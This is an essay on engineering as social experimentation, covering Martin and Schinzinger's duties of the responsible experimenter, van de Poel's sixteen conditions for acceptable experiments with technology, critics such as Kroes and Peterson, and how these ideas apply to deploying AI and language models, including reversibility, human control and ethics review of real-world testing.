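# Engineering as social experimentation and the deployment of AI

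## What did Martin and Schinzinger mean by calling engineering a social experiment?

Engineering as social experimentation is the view that engineers who bring a product or a large project into use are running an experiment whose subjects are the people who live with the results. The philosopher Mike W. Martin and the electrical engineer Roland Schinzinger proposed it in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They concluded that engineers owe the public much of what medical researchers owe the people in their trials, including informed consent and continued monitoring of the effects. Informed consent means voluntary agreement to take part, given with the information a reasonable person would need. Other writers have since applied the idea to nuclear power, genetically modified crops, sunscreens with nanoparticles and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

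Introducing a technology into society is a social experiment in this sense when people can fully learn its effects only by doing so. It need not be planned as research. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) uses the term "de facto" experiment for cases where people face unknown effects without anyone having designed a study. The subjects are everyone the technology affects, whether or not they use it. A dam's subjects include the village below it as well as the city that drinks its water.

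Schinzinger worked in industry in Japan and at Westinghouse before becoming a founding faculty member at the University of California, Irvine. Martin taught philosophy at Chapman University. Their chapter on experimentation has remained in *Ethics in Engineering* through many revisions, and it is still chapter 4 in the current edition, for which the engineering educator Qin Zhu joined Martin as co-author.

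The philosopher Martin Peterson has dated the idea to the 1970s, but the textbook supports only a date of 1983. The idea quite possibly came up in conversation earlier, since an American programme, the National Project on Philosophy and Engineering Ethics, began bringing philosophers and engineers together in 1978. The broader idea is much older. As van de Poel recounts, John Dewey described the introduction of policy measures as a kind of experiment, and the Chicago sociologist Robert Park called the city a social laboratory. Martin and Schinzinger turned this broader idea into a claim about the duties of engineers.

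### The argument

Martin and Schinzinger begin with the *Titanic*. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments and it could float with four of them flooded, but its designers had not planned for a worse collision. In April 1912 an iceberg opened more than four, and about 1,500 people died when the ship sank. It had lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, which was still more than British rules required, because regulators had written those rules for smaller ships.

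Martin and Schinzinger base their case on three features of engineering. The first is that engineers act on partial knowledge, since they would never build anything if they waited until they knew everything. They calculate with simplified models, buy materials of uneven quality, and cannot foresee every load or use.

It is therefore uncertain both whether the thing will break and how it will affect people and the environment. A dam that holds may still ruin a fishery or scatter a community. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, give the Aswan High Dam as an example. When it was built, people saw it as a complex technology at most. Experts now generally accept that such dams are experiments with the environment, the climate and even the movement of the earth's crust.

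The remaining feature is that engineers get part of the knowledge they need to improve a product from its use after it leaves the factory. Somebody has to collect that knowledge and pass it on, and Martin and Schinzinger complain that engineers often fail to do so. Their example is again the *Titanic*, which had too few lifeboats even though most of those aboard the steamship *Arctic* had died for want of them in 1854, nearly six decades earlier.

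Martin and Schinzinger write that in engineering "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects" (1996 edition, quoted in Fisher and Lightner's *Entering the Social Experiment*, 2009). They compare it to the testing of new drugs, but on a far larger scale. They use this comparison to move from describing engineering to arguing for a set of duties.

Farmers and legislators, like engineers, work with partial knowledge and uncertain outcomes, so this notion of experiment is very wide. Teachers have applied it broadly. Oregon State University's *Class Discussion Questions for Chapter 4, Engineering As Social Experimentation* invites students to consider the internet, cellular telephones, a skyscraper and the American air traffic control system as candidates. Van de Poel uses a narrower notion that would exclude a new bridge of a known design. The wider notion still has some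 merit. The *Titanic* was in most respects a larger version of a familiar kind of ship, and that familiarity helped to hide what its builders and regulators did not know.

### What the authors concede

Martin and Schinzinger concede that launching a product is not an experiment in the full scientific sense, first because engineers lack the control a scientist has. A researcher testing a drug assigns volunteers at random to a treatment group and a comparison group. A car maker cannot do this because buyers decide who drives the car, where and how hard, so the engineer can use only the comparisons that happen to be available.

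Engineers also seek different knowledge from scientists. Scientists experiment to discover something new and general, whereas engineers mostly want the product to work and may set out to learn only whether the design is adequate. Engineers can still learn a great deal from a product in use, but they have to make a deliberate effort, because the project will go ahead whether they learn from it or not.

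Medical researchers must obtain consent, but engineers usually do not ask for it. Martin and Schinzinger treat this gap as a failing that engineers ought to repair, whereas they accept the gaps in control and knowledge as facts about the work.

Getting informed consent from a buyer or a passenger is fairly straightforward. The person must agree freely, be competent to decide, and have the relevant information in a form they can understand. Fisher and Lightner report that Martin and Schinzinger's model was the responsible physician who tells a patient about possible side effects before prescribing a drug.

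When nobody can readily identify a project's subjects individually, Martin and Schinzinger substitute proxy consent. Their 1996 edition sets two conditions for it, which van de Poel quotes from page 87. Someone must have widely shared the "information that a rational person would need" in a form people can understand, and a group that "collectively represents many subjects of like interests, concerns, and exposure to risk" must have consented on the subject's behalf.

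The last phrase excludes many convenient representatives because it requires them to share the exposure. A residents' association downwind of a planned incinerator might qualify, but a chamber of commerce on the other side of the city would not, however many members it had, because its members would not breathe the smoke. Van de Poel later found consent inadequate as the main test for unfamiliar technologies and proposed sixteen conditions instead, but the requirement that representatives share the exposure is useful whichever approach one takes.

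### The responsible experimenter

Consent covers what the public must know and agree to, but not how engineers themselves should behave. For that, Martin and Schinzinger describe four traits of a responsible experimenter.

Conscientiousness, as they use the word, means a commitment to protect the people in the experiment and respect their right of consent, even when an employer has assigned the engineer a much narrower task. A comprehensive perspective is the habit of looking past one's own component to the whole project. An engineer who designs a sound bulkhead but never asks about the lifeboats lacks this perspective. It also involves remembering that the project is an experiment, trying to imagine its side effects, and making a reasonable effort to monitor them.

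Moral autonomy means that engineers reach their moral views by their own reasoning, instead of adopting the firm's, and stay personally involved in the work. Accountability is the willingness to answer for results and to open one's decisions to moral scrutiny. Martin and Schinzinger knew how easily employees give up accountability, and they cite psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks to a stranger because a man in charge told them to continue.

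The duty to monitor follows from the claim that use is a source of knowledge. If a release is an experiment, an engineer who never checks the results has exposed people to risk without learning from the experiment. Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on the findings, so Martin and Schinzinger also ask for a "safe exit": a product should fail safely, or its users should be able to abandon it safely or, at the very least, escape it unharmed. Examples include lifeboats for everyone aboard a ship and a workable plan for evacuating the towns around a nuclear plant.

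The comparison with the physician is weaker than it looks because, as Fisher and Lightner point out, a doctor has studied the body in which the side effects will occur, while engineers have no comparable training in how a society takes up a technology. Even an honest engineer can therefore have little to disclose about a technology's social effects. Fisher and Lightner want directors of university laboratories to discuss the social side of a project with their graduate students in their existing research meetings. They add that the students have a right to this discussion as well as a duty to use it, since they too are entering an experiment whose consequences nobody has explained to them.

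Martin and Schinzinger reasonably call engineers the main technical enablers of social and technical change, though not the only ones. But a salaried engineer rarely has the power to decide when a product ships or how many people it reaches. A firm could therefore behave badly even if its engineers had all four traits.

### Society as a laboratory

Krohn and Weyer, at the University of Bielefeld, came to a similar idea from the sociology of science, but they focus much more on institutions than on character. They argue that since the seventeenth century, society has excused scientists from the social consequences of their errors, on the condition that research is contained. Laboratory work must be reversible or have effects outside that are too small to matter, and theories must not enter everyday life before other scientists have accepted them. When researchers can test a technology only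 by putting it to use, the research is no longer contained and the public carries the risk of scientific error.

Krohn and Weyer's best example is a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In 1974, a major American study of reactor safety did not consider that a fire in cable insulation could start a serious accident. The following year, a worker at Browns Ferry started such a fire while using a candle to search for leaks. Later simulations that took this danger into account revealed deficiencies in almost all American reactors. Krohn and Weyer observe that safety researchers depend on the accidents they are trying to prevent to test their theories.

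They use the word "experiment" more strictly than Martin and Schinzinger do. They say experimental research has three elements: a theoretical design with hypotheses about what will happen; a situation in which somebody can test those hypotheses, with some control over the conditions and a way to observe the effects; and an organised research process with ties to scientific institutions. The elements need not all be part of one person's plan, so an airline or a navy can take part in an experiment without intending to. But if there is no organised research at all, they would speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes".

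The two accounts therefore disagree about a company that releases a product and never studies it. Under Martin and Schinzinger's older account, the company has run an experiment irresponsibly, while under Krohn and Weyer's it has not run an experiment at all. The older account is better for assigning blame, since a firm should not be able to escape an experimenter's duties by choosing not to study its product.

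### Is it really an experiment?

Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology, thinks the word "experiment" is out of place even when people record the results. Experimenters in the natural and social sciences control what they study and under which conditions, though not the outcome. In *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing*, Schiaffonati (2015) summarizes the two assumptions Kroes finds behind this practice, that the experimenter is not part of the system under study and that he or she controls the set-up and the variables.

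Neither assumption holds for what Kroes calls a socio-technical system. An electricity supply includes laws, billing arrangements, insurers and operators as well as cables and turbines. The operators may strike, or refuse on moral grounds to follow a protocol. Regulators and companies keep redesigning parts of the system from the inside while it runs. Nobody controls it from outside, and people cannot agree where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

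Kroes also worries that calling off an experiment may not restore the earlier state. This matters because one attraction of treating a launch as an experiment is the thought that someone can call it off if it goes badly. An engineer who tests how much load a beam can take before it buckles does not get the straight beam back. Worse, the unexpected behaviour may destroy the means of stopping, as it did in the test that led to the disaster at Chernobyl. Kroes concludes that one should be cautious about applying moral rules from the laboratory, such as informed consent, to the introduction of a technology.

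Viola Schiaffonati, who works on the philosophy of computing in Milan, replies by loosening the idea of control without abandoning it. Traditional experimenters exercise control *a priori*, anticipating the scenario and fixing the factors before they start. In what she calls explorative experiments, much of the control comes *a posteriori*, after the artefact has entered its environment. Her example is a search-and-rescue robot crossing a disaster site. Its designers may have prepared it for obstacles with straight edges, but they cannot predict well what it will do when it meets round ones or its wheels slip. They still choose what to investigate, arrange the robot's behaviour for the trial, measure its performance, and revise the design afterwards.

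That is a form of control, and it resembles the monitoring Martin and Schinzinger asked for. But Schiaffonati herself calls the notion very preliminary and says her robots are social experiments only in a weak sense. A rescue team can also physically remove a robot.

In *Experiments* (2015), Sven Ove Hansson defines an experiment in the standard scientific sense more strictly, as a procedure of interventions that aim at a predictable outcome, or at least at predictable aspects of one. A product launch often meets this definition for the product's function, because the makers expect the product to work and can check whether it does. The launch usually does not meet it for wider social effects, because nobody has said what to look for.

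Kroes is right, then, that without a comparison group or a stable system, observers of a launch will often be unable to say which effects the technology caused. His point also makes it harder to identify the experimenter, and so to say who must answer for the result. It weakens the moral claim much less. Martin and Schinzinger had already conceded the lack of control, and they base their case for duties on the fact that some people's decisions expose others to effects that nobody yet knows. Bad study design does not weaken the exposed people's claim to information or protection, and if anything strengthens it.

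The point about stopping mostly still holds, and Schiaffonati's reply barely addresses it. Krohn and Weyer describe how the herbicide Agent Orange was sprayed in Vietnam for a decade from 1961. American experts collected data during the war, and their evaluation showed that the herbicides endangered the environment and caused birth defects. This was control after introduction, in that people measured the effects, learned from them and could change course. But officials could not recover the herbicide already sprayed, even if they ordered the spraying to stop.

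## When is an experiment with a new technology acceptable?

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a problem now known as the control dilemma. While a technology is new, its makers and regulators can still change it easily, but they are unsure of its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have often built so much around the technology that it is hard to change.

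Most attempts to escape the dilemma have relied on better prediction. Van de Poel lists several approaches in which designers try to foresee social consequences early and design for them. He supports these efforts but expects surprises anyway, and he worries that forecasters will focus on thrilling scenarios instead of likely ones. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later said that this was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

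Van de Poel instead proposes that people introduce a technology gradually, watch for its effects as they emerge, and use what they learn to improve it. The idea comes from political thought. Karl Popper argued in 1945 for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers try a change in a limited part of society and learn from their mistakes before going further. The political scientist Charles Lindblom added in 1959 that planners never have enough information, or capacity to process it, to plan everything rationally. Usually the best they can do is take small steps and correct them, which he called muddling through. Collingridge later traced several costly technical failures to a lack of this flexibility.

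Trial and error only works if people can survive the errors. An unlikely catastrophe may still deserve attention in advance if it would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so the grey goo example is less persuasive than van de Poel suggests. His list of conditions still allows some foresight, since it requires people to use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks before experimenting.

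The dilemma is also less severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, credits industrial democracies with managing many technological risks well since the 1970s. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators can act before they have experience with the engine. Even then, they tend to act late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up, which counts as a success only if the environment does not collapse in the meantime. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability.

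Van de Poel's argument covers only what he calls experimental technology, meaning technology that has been in operation too little for people to readily judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, surely qualifies, unlike a new bridge of a known design. Google could test in a laboratory whether the display worked, but not how people would behave in a café where any customer might be filming them. Van de Poel admits that the line between experimental and established technology is hard to draw. Operators have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years, so nuclear power is in some respects no longer experimental, but fifty years is very little experience for judging the storage of waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

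### Why he gives up on consent

Even if releasing a technology is an experiment on people, Van de Poel thinks that asking for their consent first fails as a general test of whether the experiment is acceptable, partly because nobody could find everyone the technology might affect. Google could ask the buyers of its smart glasses, for example, but not every passer-by.

Even if a company could ask everyone for consent, requiring it would give each person a veto, a point Van de Poel takes from Sven Ove Hansson. A patient can refuse an experimental drug without stopping other patients from taking it. Some technological risks are also individual. For example, a person who distrusts sunscreen with nanoparticles can buy another kind. But an explosion at a chemical plant would harm neighbours whether they had agreed to the plant or refused. To respect every refusal, the company would have to abandon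 the plant, however much good it would do.

Consent also requires information that may not exist for an experimental technology. In a clinical trial, by contrast, doctors usually know at least what kinds of effects are possible, even if they cannot say how probable each one is.

Martin and Schinzinger proposed proxy consent for cases where asking everyone is impossible, but they do not say whether the representative group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member can still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented, and van de Poel doubts that the result is still informed consent. He thinks it may be a different but defensible way of respecting people's autonomy.

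The argument about vetoes seems right for chemical plants, but it gives no reason to skip consent where people can decline individually. The argument about information proves less than it appears to, because people can agree to something whose effects are unknown if they are told honestly that the effects are unknown. Van de Poel also looks beyond consent because he thinks it is not enough even in medicine. He cites the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who argued in 2000 that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a clinical study ethical.

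### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel therefore turns to the broader principles behind the rules of medical research. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress name four: non-maleficence (avoid doing harm), beneficence (do good), respect for autonomy, and justice. Van de Poel had published a very similar list of conditions for nuclear energy in 2011. He had suggested that such conditions could be derived from the four principles, as had Robaey and Simons in *Responsible management of social experiments* (2015), but he had not yet worked out the derivation in detail.

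To do so, he read three codes article by article. The Nuremberg Code was a response to Nazi experiments on human beings. The Helsinki Declaration, which he read in its 2013 version, guides doctors who do research. The Common Rule is the American federal regulation on research with human subjects, and he used only the criteria in it that review boards apply when approving studies. He labelled each article with the principle that would justify it, and added another if a single principle could not explain all of the article's requirements.

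Almost every article fitted the four principles, except for some explanatory passages and two articles that gave duties to particular people, which Van de Poel labelled "responsibility". *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies his framework to technology at work, treats responsibility as a fifth principle. Van de Poel himself thinks responsibility adds no new obligations but determines who must meet those that the four principles already impose.

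A good fit is only weak evidence that the four principles are the right ones, because they are broad enough to cover almost any sensible rule and van de Poel did the labelling himself. But the exercise did show that the Nuremberg Code has no article on justice, while the two codes that people have kept revising do. Robaey and Simons likewise found justice lacking in current policies for introducing new technologies.

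Van de Poel then grouped similar articles and asked whether each rule made sense outside medicine. The duties to monitor an experiment and to stop it if necessary carried over almost unchanged. The Nuremberg rule against causing death or disabling injury became a duty to contain risks as far as reasonably possible, since nobody can rule out specific harms from a technology whose effects are unknown. Medical codes also require qualified experimenters, but no single trained scientist is in charge when engineers, companies and governments introduce a technology together. He replaced that rule with a requirement for a clear division of responsibilities.

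Van de Poel left out a few rules, including the duties to register a study in a public database and to publish its results. Leaving out publication seems a mistake, because he wants experiments to teach society something, and a company that watched its product carefully but kept the findings to itself would teach society very little. His requirement to inform the people in the experiment might cover some of this, but he does not say that it extends to results.

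The table gives the sixteen conditions in shortened form, using his numbers.

| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. No other reasonable means of learning about the risks and benefits remain. |
| | 2. Somebody monitors data and risks while addressing privacy concerns. |
| | 3. The people in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. |
| | 4. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible. |
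| | 5. They scale up consciously, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more. |
| | 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in of the technology. |
| | 7. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
| Beneficence | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. |
| | 9. It is clear who is responsible for each stage, from setting up the experiment to stopping it. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The experimental subjects receive information about the experiment. |
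| | 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it. |
| | 12. The subjects can influence each stage, from setting up the experiment to stopping it. |
| | 13. The subjects can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection, or particularly profit from the technology. |
| | 15. Potential hazards and benefits fall fairly. |
| | 16. Harm is reversible or, where that is impossible, the people harmed receive compensation. |

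Condition 1 means that a company may not use the public to find out what it could have learned from a laboratory or field test. The conditions on scale, flexibility and resilience put gradual introduction into practice. Resilience here is the ability to cope with harms that nobody foresaw. Van de Poel takes the idea from Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that efforts to prevent expected risks often weaken resilience.

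Lock-in happens when people stop considering alternatives to a technology or find it much harder to switch. In *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, Lotte Asveld examines one case, European policy on first-generation biofuels. Supporters first hailed these fuels as green. By the time doubts had grown about their effects, many member states had an economic interest in them and fiercely resisted changing the policy.

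Van de Poel requires a social benefit because an experimental technology may always do unknown harm, and he argues that exposing people to it is permissible only if some good is likely to result. This is his answer to the objection that companies should be free to sell whatever does no harm to others. He does not ask for benefits to outweigh risks, as medical codes do, because nobody can calculate that balance when the risks are unknown. His position is consistent, but it makes condition 8 easy to meet. Almost any product that people want to use will have some social benefit, so the other conditions have to rule out most of the unacceptable experiments.

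### Protecting people from the majority

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval because many of the risks are collective. If a whole region must either live with a technology or go without it, somebody has to decide for everyone, and a parliament or another democratically legitimate body has a better claim to do so than a company. Collective approval can bind people who disagree, so no single person can veto the experiment.

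Democratic approval also creates a danger that van de Poel calls a tyranny of the majority. For example, a parliament might approve a nuclear waste storage site in a thinly populated district, where most voters get the electricity but few live near the waste. He relies on conditions 12 to 16 to prevent such exploitation. The people in the district must have a say in how the project runs and be able to withdraw from it. The government must protect the vulnerable among them, share the burdens and benefits fairly, and compensate people for any harm it cannot undo.

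The right to withdraw is the weakest of these protections, because van de Poel's objection to consent also applies to it. A person can stop using a sunscreen, but a family can withdraw from a waste store only by moving house. If withdrawal meant closing the store, each family would have a veto again. For collective risks, people outvoted by the majority therefore depend mainly on having a say, on fair distribution and on compensation. Those protections are worth having, but the government that approved the project will often also decide whether it has provided them.

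### When the conditions conflict

Van de Poel calls the conditions *prima facie* obligations, a term he takes from Beauchamp and Childress. People must meet each one unless they have a stronger moral reason not to. He expects others to revise the list as they gain experience with it, and to make it more specific for particular technologies. He means it to structure an argument about whether a technology is acceptable, and says it is not a checklist. He thinks it would be arrogant to offer a formula that replaced that argument.

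Van de Poel's conditions can easily conflict, and he does not rank them. A small trial in one town limits harm, as condition 5 asks, but it puts all of the early risk on that town, which is hard to reconcile with distributing risk fairly. Keeping children out of an experiment protects them, but then nobody learns how the technology affects children until it is in wide use. Close monitoring may require collecting data that people would rather keep private. And if a technology might save lives, people could die during the months spent seeking democratic approval.

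In *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher asked whether some conditions are essential to any legitimate experiment and whether society may discard others for the sake of progress. He expected both questions to remain exceptionally difficult. Jan Bergen, who has written about burying nuclear waste, considers it indispensable that people be able to stop the experiment and undo its consequences. Van de Poel is less strict and accepts compensation where harm is irreversible.

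There is a good case for giving special weight to the ability to stop an experiment, because if the people in charge wrongly judge that the benefits are likely or the burdens are fair, they can correct the mistake only if they can still change course. Compensation is a poor substitute for stopping when the harm is death or falls on people not yet born. But making reversibility an absolute requirement would rule out almost any technology that changes how people live, because nobody can fully undo what they have learned or become used to.

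Van de Poel also does not say who decides when one condition overrides another. A company that wants to launch quickly will conclude that its own reasons justify setting a condition aside. Van de Poel leaves a fuller discussion of how to organise public debate on such matters for another article. Giving the decision to the democratic bodies in condition 11 would fit his framework, as would requiring whoever sets a condition aside to defend that choice in public.

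Danaher also doubted that the framework was practical for digital products. No regulator asked Apple to run trials before it launched the iPhone in 2007, whereas a new cancer drug would have needed about a decade of them. Society has mostly let the market decide which digital technologies are acceptable, and he thought changing this would take a major cultural and political shift. In 2016 he saw such a shift only in self-driving cars, where the dangers were more obvious.

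### Does the word "experiment" add anything?

The philosopher Martin Peterson has a more basic objection. Van de Poel would have people ask whether a technology is an acceptable social experiment, instead of the traditional question of whether it is ethically acceptable. In his 2013 reply to van de Poel, *New Technologies Should not be Treated as Social Experiments*, Peterson does not see what they would gain by the change. *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (Peterson, 2017) considers three possible motives for it and criticises all three.

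Peterson argued that talk of experiments draws attention to the rhetoric around a technology, which is irrelevant to whether the technology is acceptable. One of his examples was President Truman and the atomic bomb. Van de Poel replied the same year, in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), that it clearly matters whether there were other ways to end the war, and that the traditional question of whether a technology is acceptable does not cover this.

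That reply works only if we read the traditional question as being about the bomb alone. Peterson could say that anyone who seriously asks whether using the bomb was acceptable will also ask about the alternatives. He could make the same point about most of the sixteen conditions, since a regulator can demand monitoring, a gradual release and a means of stopping without calling the technology an experiment.

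Van de Poel's comparison with medicine is a better argument. An ethics committee can approve a drug trial when nobody yet knows whether the drug should go on sale, which is why the trial is held. The committee decides whether the trial is acceptable, and it can decide this soundly before the drug regulator decides whether to allow sales. Similarly, a city might reasonably allow fifty self-driving taxis on its streets without knowing whether it should allow fifty thousand.

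People should also ask more than once whether an experiment is acceptable. Taebi, Roeser and van de Poel (2012), in *The ethics of nuclear power*, describe nuclear energy as an ongoing experiment whose moral acceptability people should keep reassessing. Asveld adds that people may learn about their values as well as the technology's effects, since a new technology can change what they care about or how they balance one value against another. An assessment made before the launch cannot take account of these changes in values.

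Peterson's claim is stronger if he means that the new question is easier. A summary of *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a chapter in his engineering ethics textbook from Oxford University Press, says only that it might be. The question is not simple, since it involves sixteen conditions with no ranking, but much of the evidence needed to answer it is available at the time of the decision. An inspector can check today whether a company is monitoring its product and is able to withdraw it, while nobody can yet know what the product will have done to society in twenty years.

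The traditional question remains, though. By van de Poel's definition, a technology stops being experimental once people have enough experience to judge it, and they must then decide whether to keep it. It is uncertain how well his approach would prepare them for that decision. From 1972 to 1995, the United States formally assessed new technologies before their introduction, but according to the same chapter summary, no institution has ever formally tested the idea of treating them as continuing experiments.

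## What changes when the technology is AI?

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023), van de Poel argues that AI is likely to surprise people more often than most earlier technologies, and that the surprises will be harder to correct. He distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to schools. If the tutor makes algebra mistakes because the company never checked for them, the cause is lack of due care. If it weakens pupils' memory in a way nobody had reason to suspect, the cause is ignorance. If its effect depends on choices people have not yet made, such as whether schools will employ fewer teachers, the cause is indeterminacy.

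Van de Poel admits that these causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction still matters, because taking more care does little to reduce ignorance or indeterminacy, and he thinks AI makes both worse. AI systems contain what he calls artificial agents, programs that fill roles once reserved for people. These agents are autonomous, meaning they can change how they operate without human intervention, and interactive, meaning they take in signals from their surroundings and act on them. Together these properties make them adaptive, so their behaviour depends on both their design and what has happened to them since.

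One common remedy is to design AI systems around human values such as fairness. Van de Poel supports this, but says it amounts to taking more care. Another is machine ethics, the attempt to give AI systems a capacity for moral reasoning. He rejects it partly because he thought such a capacity was still very far off. He also thought it unrealistic, for the foreseeable future, to worry about AI surpassing and overpowering humans, and was more worried about systems not intelligent enough for their tasks. He made these judgements in 2023, and AI has become far more capable since. His other objection to machine ethics, which has held up better, is that even a program that reasoned well about morals would act in a world whose future nobody knows, and that complex systems built to control their environment have often produced more surprises.

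### Keeping the system correctable

Van de Poel argues that people should keep control over how an AI system changes. He borrows the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about armed drones, where it means that people with adequate information and time to reflect should make any decision to kill. For a changing AI system, he thinks such control requires "meta-values", which limit how the system may develop, regardless of its purpose. His candidates include transparency about how and why the system has changed, accountability for the changes, and reversibility. He wants developers to build these in as hard constraints that the system cannot lose as it adapts. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because their meaning depends more on context and may change over time.

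He suggests that a system store versions of itself as it develops, so that people can return to an earlier one. He asks only that the system's own changes be reversible, since it would be unrealistic to ask this of all their consequences. A bank could restore last year's version of its lending software, but that would not compensate the people the newer version had wrongly turned down.

Van de Poel treats the introduction of AI as a moral experiment in which society accepts some unforeseen effects, provided that people can still intervene. Engineers often prefer to remove that freedom through design. For example, a chainsaw may run only while the user presses a switch above the rear handle, which keeps both hands away from the chain. Van de Poel approves of that switch, but thinks AI systems need to let people intervene, even if this also allows misuse. The meta-values add to his sixteen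 conditions but cannot replace them, since a perfectly reversible system might still lack democratic approval or put its risks on the wrong people.

### Does the argument fit a language model?

Van de Poel has in mind a system that keeps learning while people use it. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, doesn't have to do this. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, and these may stay the same until the next release. The definition of an AI system that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 60* does not require such learning either, since it states only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Van de Poel's argument therefore applies more directly to, say, a recommendation system that retrains every night on the day's clicks.

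A model is only part of a product, though. Users find new uses for it, and a developer may connect it to their email. The company can rewrite the model's standing instructions, and some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations that affect later answers. Van de Poel counts people and rules as parts of an AI system, and in this wider sense the system keeps changing between releases. His argument still holds, but with a different emphasis, because many of the changes are human decisions. It should be easier to hold somebody responsible for these than for a program's gradual drift. The difficulty is that several firms may each change one part without any of them seeing the combined effect.

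Fixed parameters also make his proposal for reversal easier to carry out, since a company can keep each release as a file and put it back into service. But restoring the model will not restore the product unless the company has also kept the old instructions, tools and stored notes. The company also cannot take back a payment that the newer version has sent. If it has published the parameters for anyone to download, other people can keep running the version it has withdrawn.

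A hard constraint is less convincing here because nothing inside a fixed model can oblige a company to keep the previous model or explain an update. The company's procedures determine both, and it can change them, so the meta-values would have to bind the company, through contracts or law, as well as the software.

### What developers can learn only from use

Even a model that never changes can surprise its makers. In *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025), Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that nobody can learn enough about large language models without testing them where people will use them. Mollen considers two alternatives, benchmarks and forecasts.

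Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Benchmarks may miss abilities that their designers did not think to test, and a model that scores well may not perform as well in a crowded classroom. A benchmark for "fairness" may not define fairness clearly. No test of a model in isolation can measure how employment will change when thousands of firms adopt it.

Forecasters can consider such wider effects, for example by seeking a consensus among experts, but the settings are too complex to predict with confidence, which is the difficulty behind the control dilemma. Mollen also places fears of superintelligence among the exciting but unlikely scenarios that distract forecasters. That judgement, like van de Poel's, now warrants caution.

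Mollen thinks two features of language models make matters worse. One is that they are opaque, and become more so as they get larger. OpenAI's first GPT model had about 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The other is that larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers dispute whether these abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. His argument requires only that it is hard to discover everything a model can do, which is just as true when its parameters are fixed.

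Tests in real settings can fill some of the gap. New York City's public schools tried language models for lesson planning, and the American defence department compared five models on tasks such as finding internal information. In 2023, researchers tested phishing emails on 112 Harvard students and found that the ones people wrote worked far better than the ones AI wrote. Such findings can quickly go out of date, since this one describes the models of 2023 and may not hold for later ones.

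Van de Poel expects a small and closely watched introduction to reveal problems early, so that designers can fix them. Mollen doubts that this will happen with language models. A manufacturer can redesign a car or a toaster to remove a particular fault, but faults in a language model are harder to remove. The organisation running the test also often has only paid access to somebody else's model, so it can change how it uses the model or stop using it, but it cannot change the model itself.

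Mollen's point about access is stronger than his point about repairs. Van de Poel's conditions require the people in charge to be able to adapt or stop the experiment, but a school may see harm that only a distant company can correct. A contract could at least require the company to respond to the school's findings. Mollen is too pessimistic about repairs when the tester is also the developer, since developers can retrain a model, filter its output or change its instructions. They then have to test again, because a repair may cause a new problem elsewhere.

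Mollen writes about real-world testing, meaning deliberate research on a system in its setting of use, and expressly sets aside the wider idea of technology as a social experiment. A test has an organiser and usually a plan, so a committee can examine it in advance and ask when it will end. The general release of a chatbot may expose far more people without anyone having planned to study them. Mollen's arguments about the duties of researchers therefore do not automatically apply to everyone who launches a product. Following every rule for tests also does not show that a company is justified in releasing what it tested.

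### Who has to ask an ethics committee?

University researchers generally need an ethics committee's approval to experiment on people, while a company or police force doing much the same thing often does not. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, finds no difference that would justify this. Corporate tests are not reliably safer; an experimental Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. Corporate tests also take place on the same streets and websites as academic studies, and academics may have commercial aims too. Mollen is less sure whether professional roles justify the difference, because society might reasonably expect more of scientists than of product developers.

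Unequal rules also make it possible to evade review. In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge, to find out whether this affected the mood of their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the results, but Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had collected the data independently. Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of avoiding review on purpose, but others could do so in the same way.

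His argument for treating companies and universities equally could also support freeing universities from review. He prefers stricter rules for companies, but concedes there is little evidence that ethics rules make research subjects safer. A better reason for holding companies to stricter rules is that people have the same claim to know what others are testing on them, whoever employs the testers.

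Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, applies the word "experiment" more widely. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she describes generative AI as an extreme case of unregulated experimentation on society. She points to the habit of treating software as a "continual beta", which is never finished and whose users the company watches in real time. She objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the subjects of the experiment, and she wants regulators to widen their definition of experimentation. Her account fits mass releases better than Mollen's does, but a regulator that adopted it would still need a way to separate the changes that deserve review from the many minor updates that don't.

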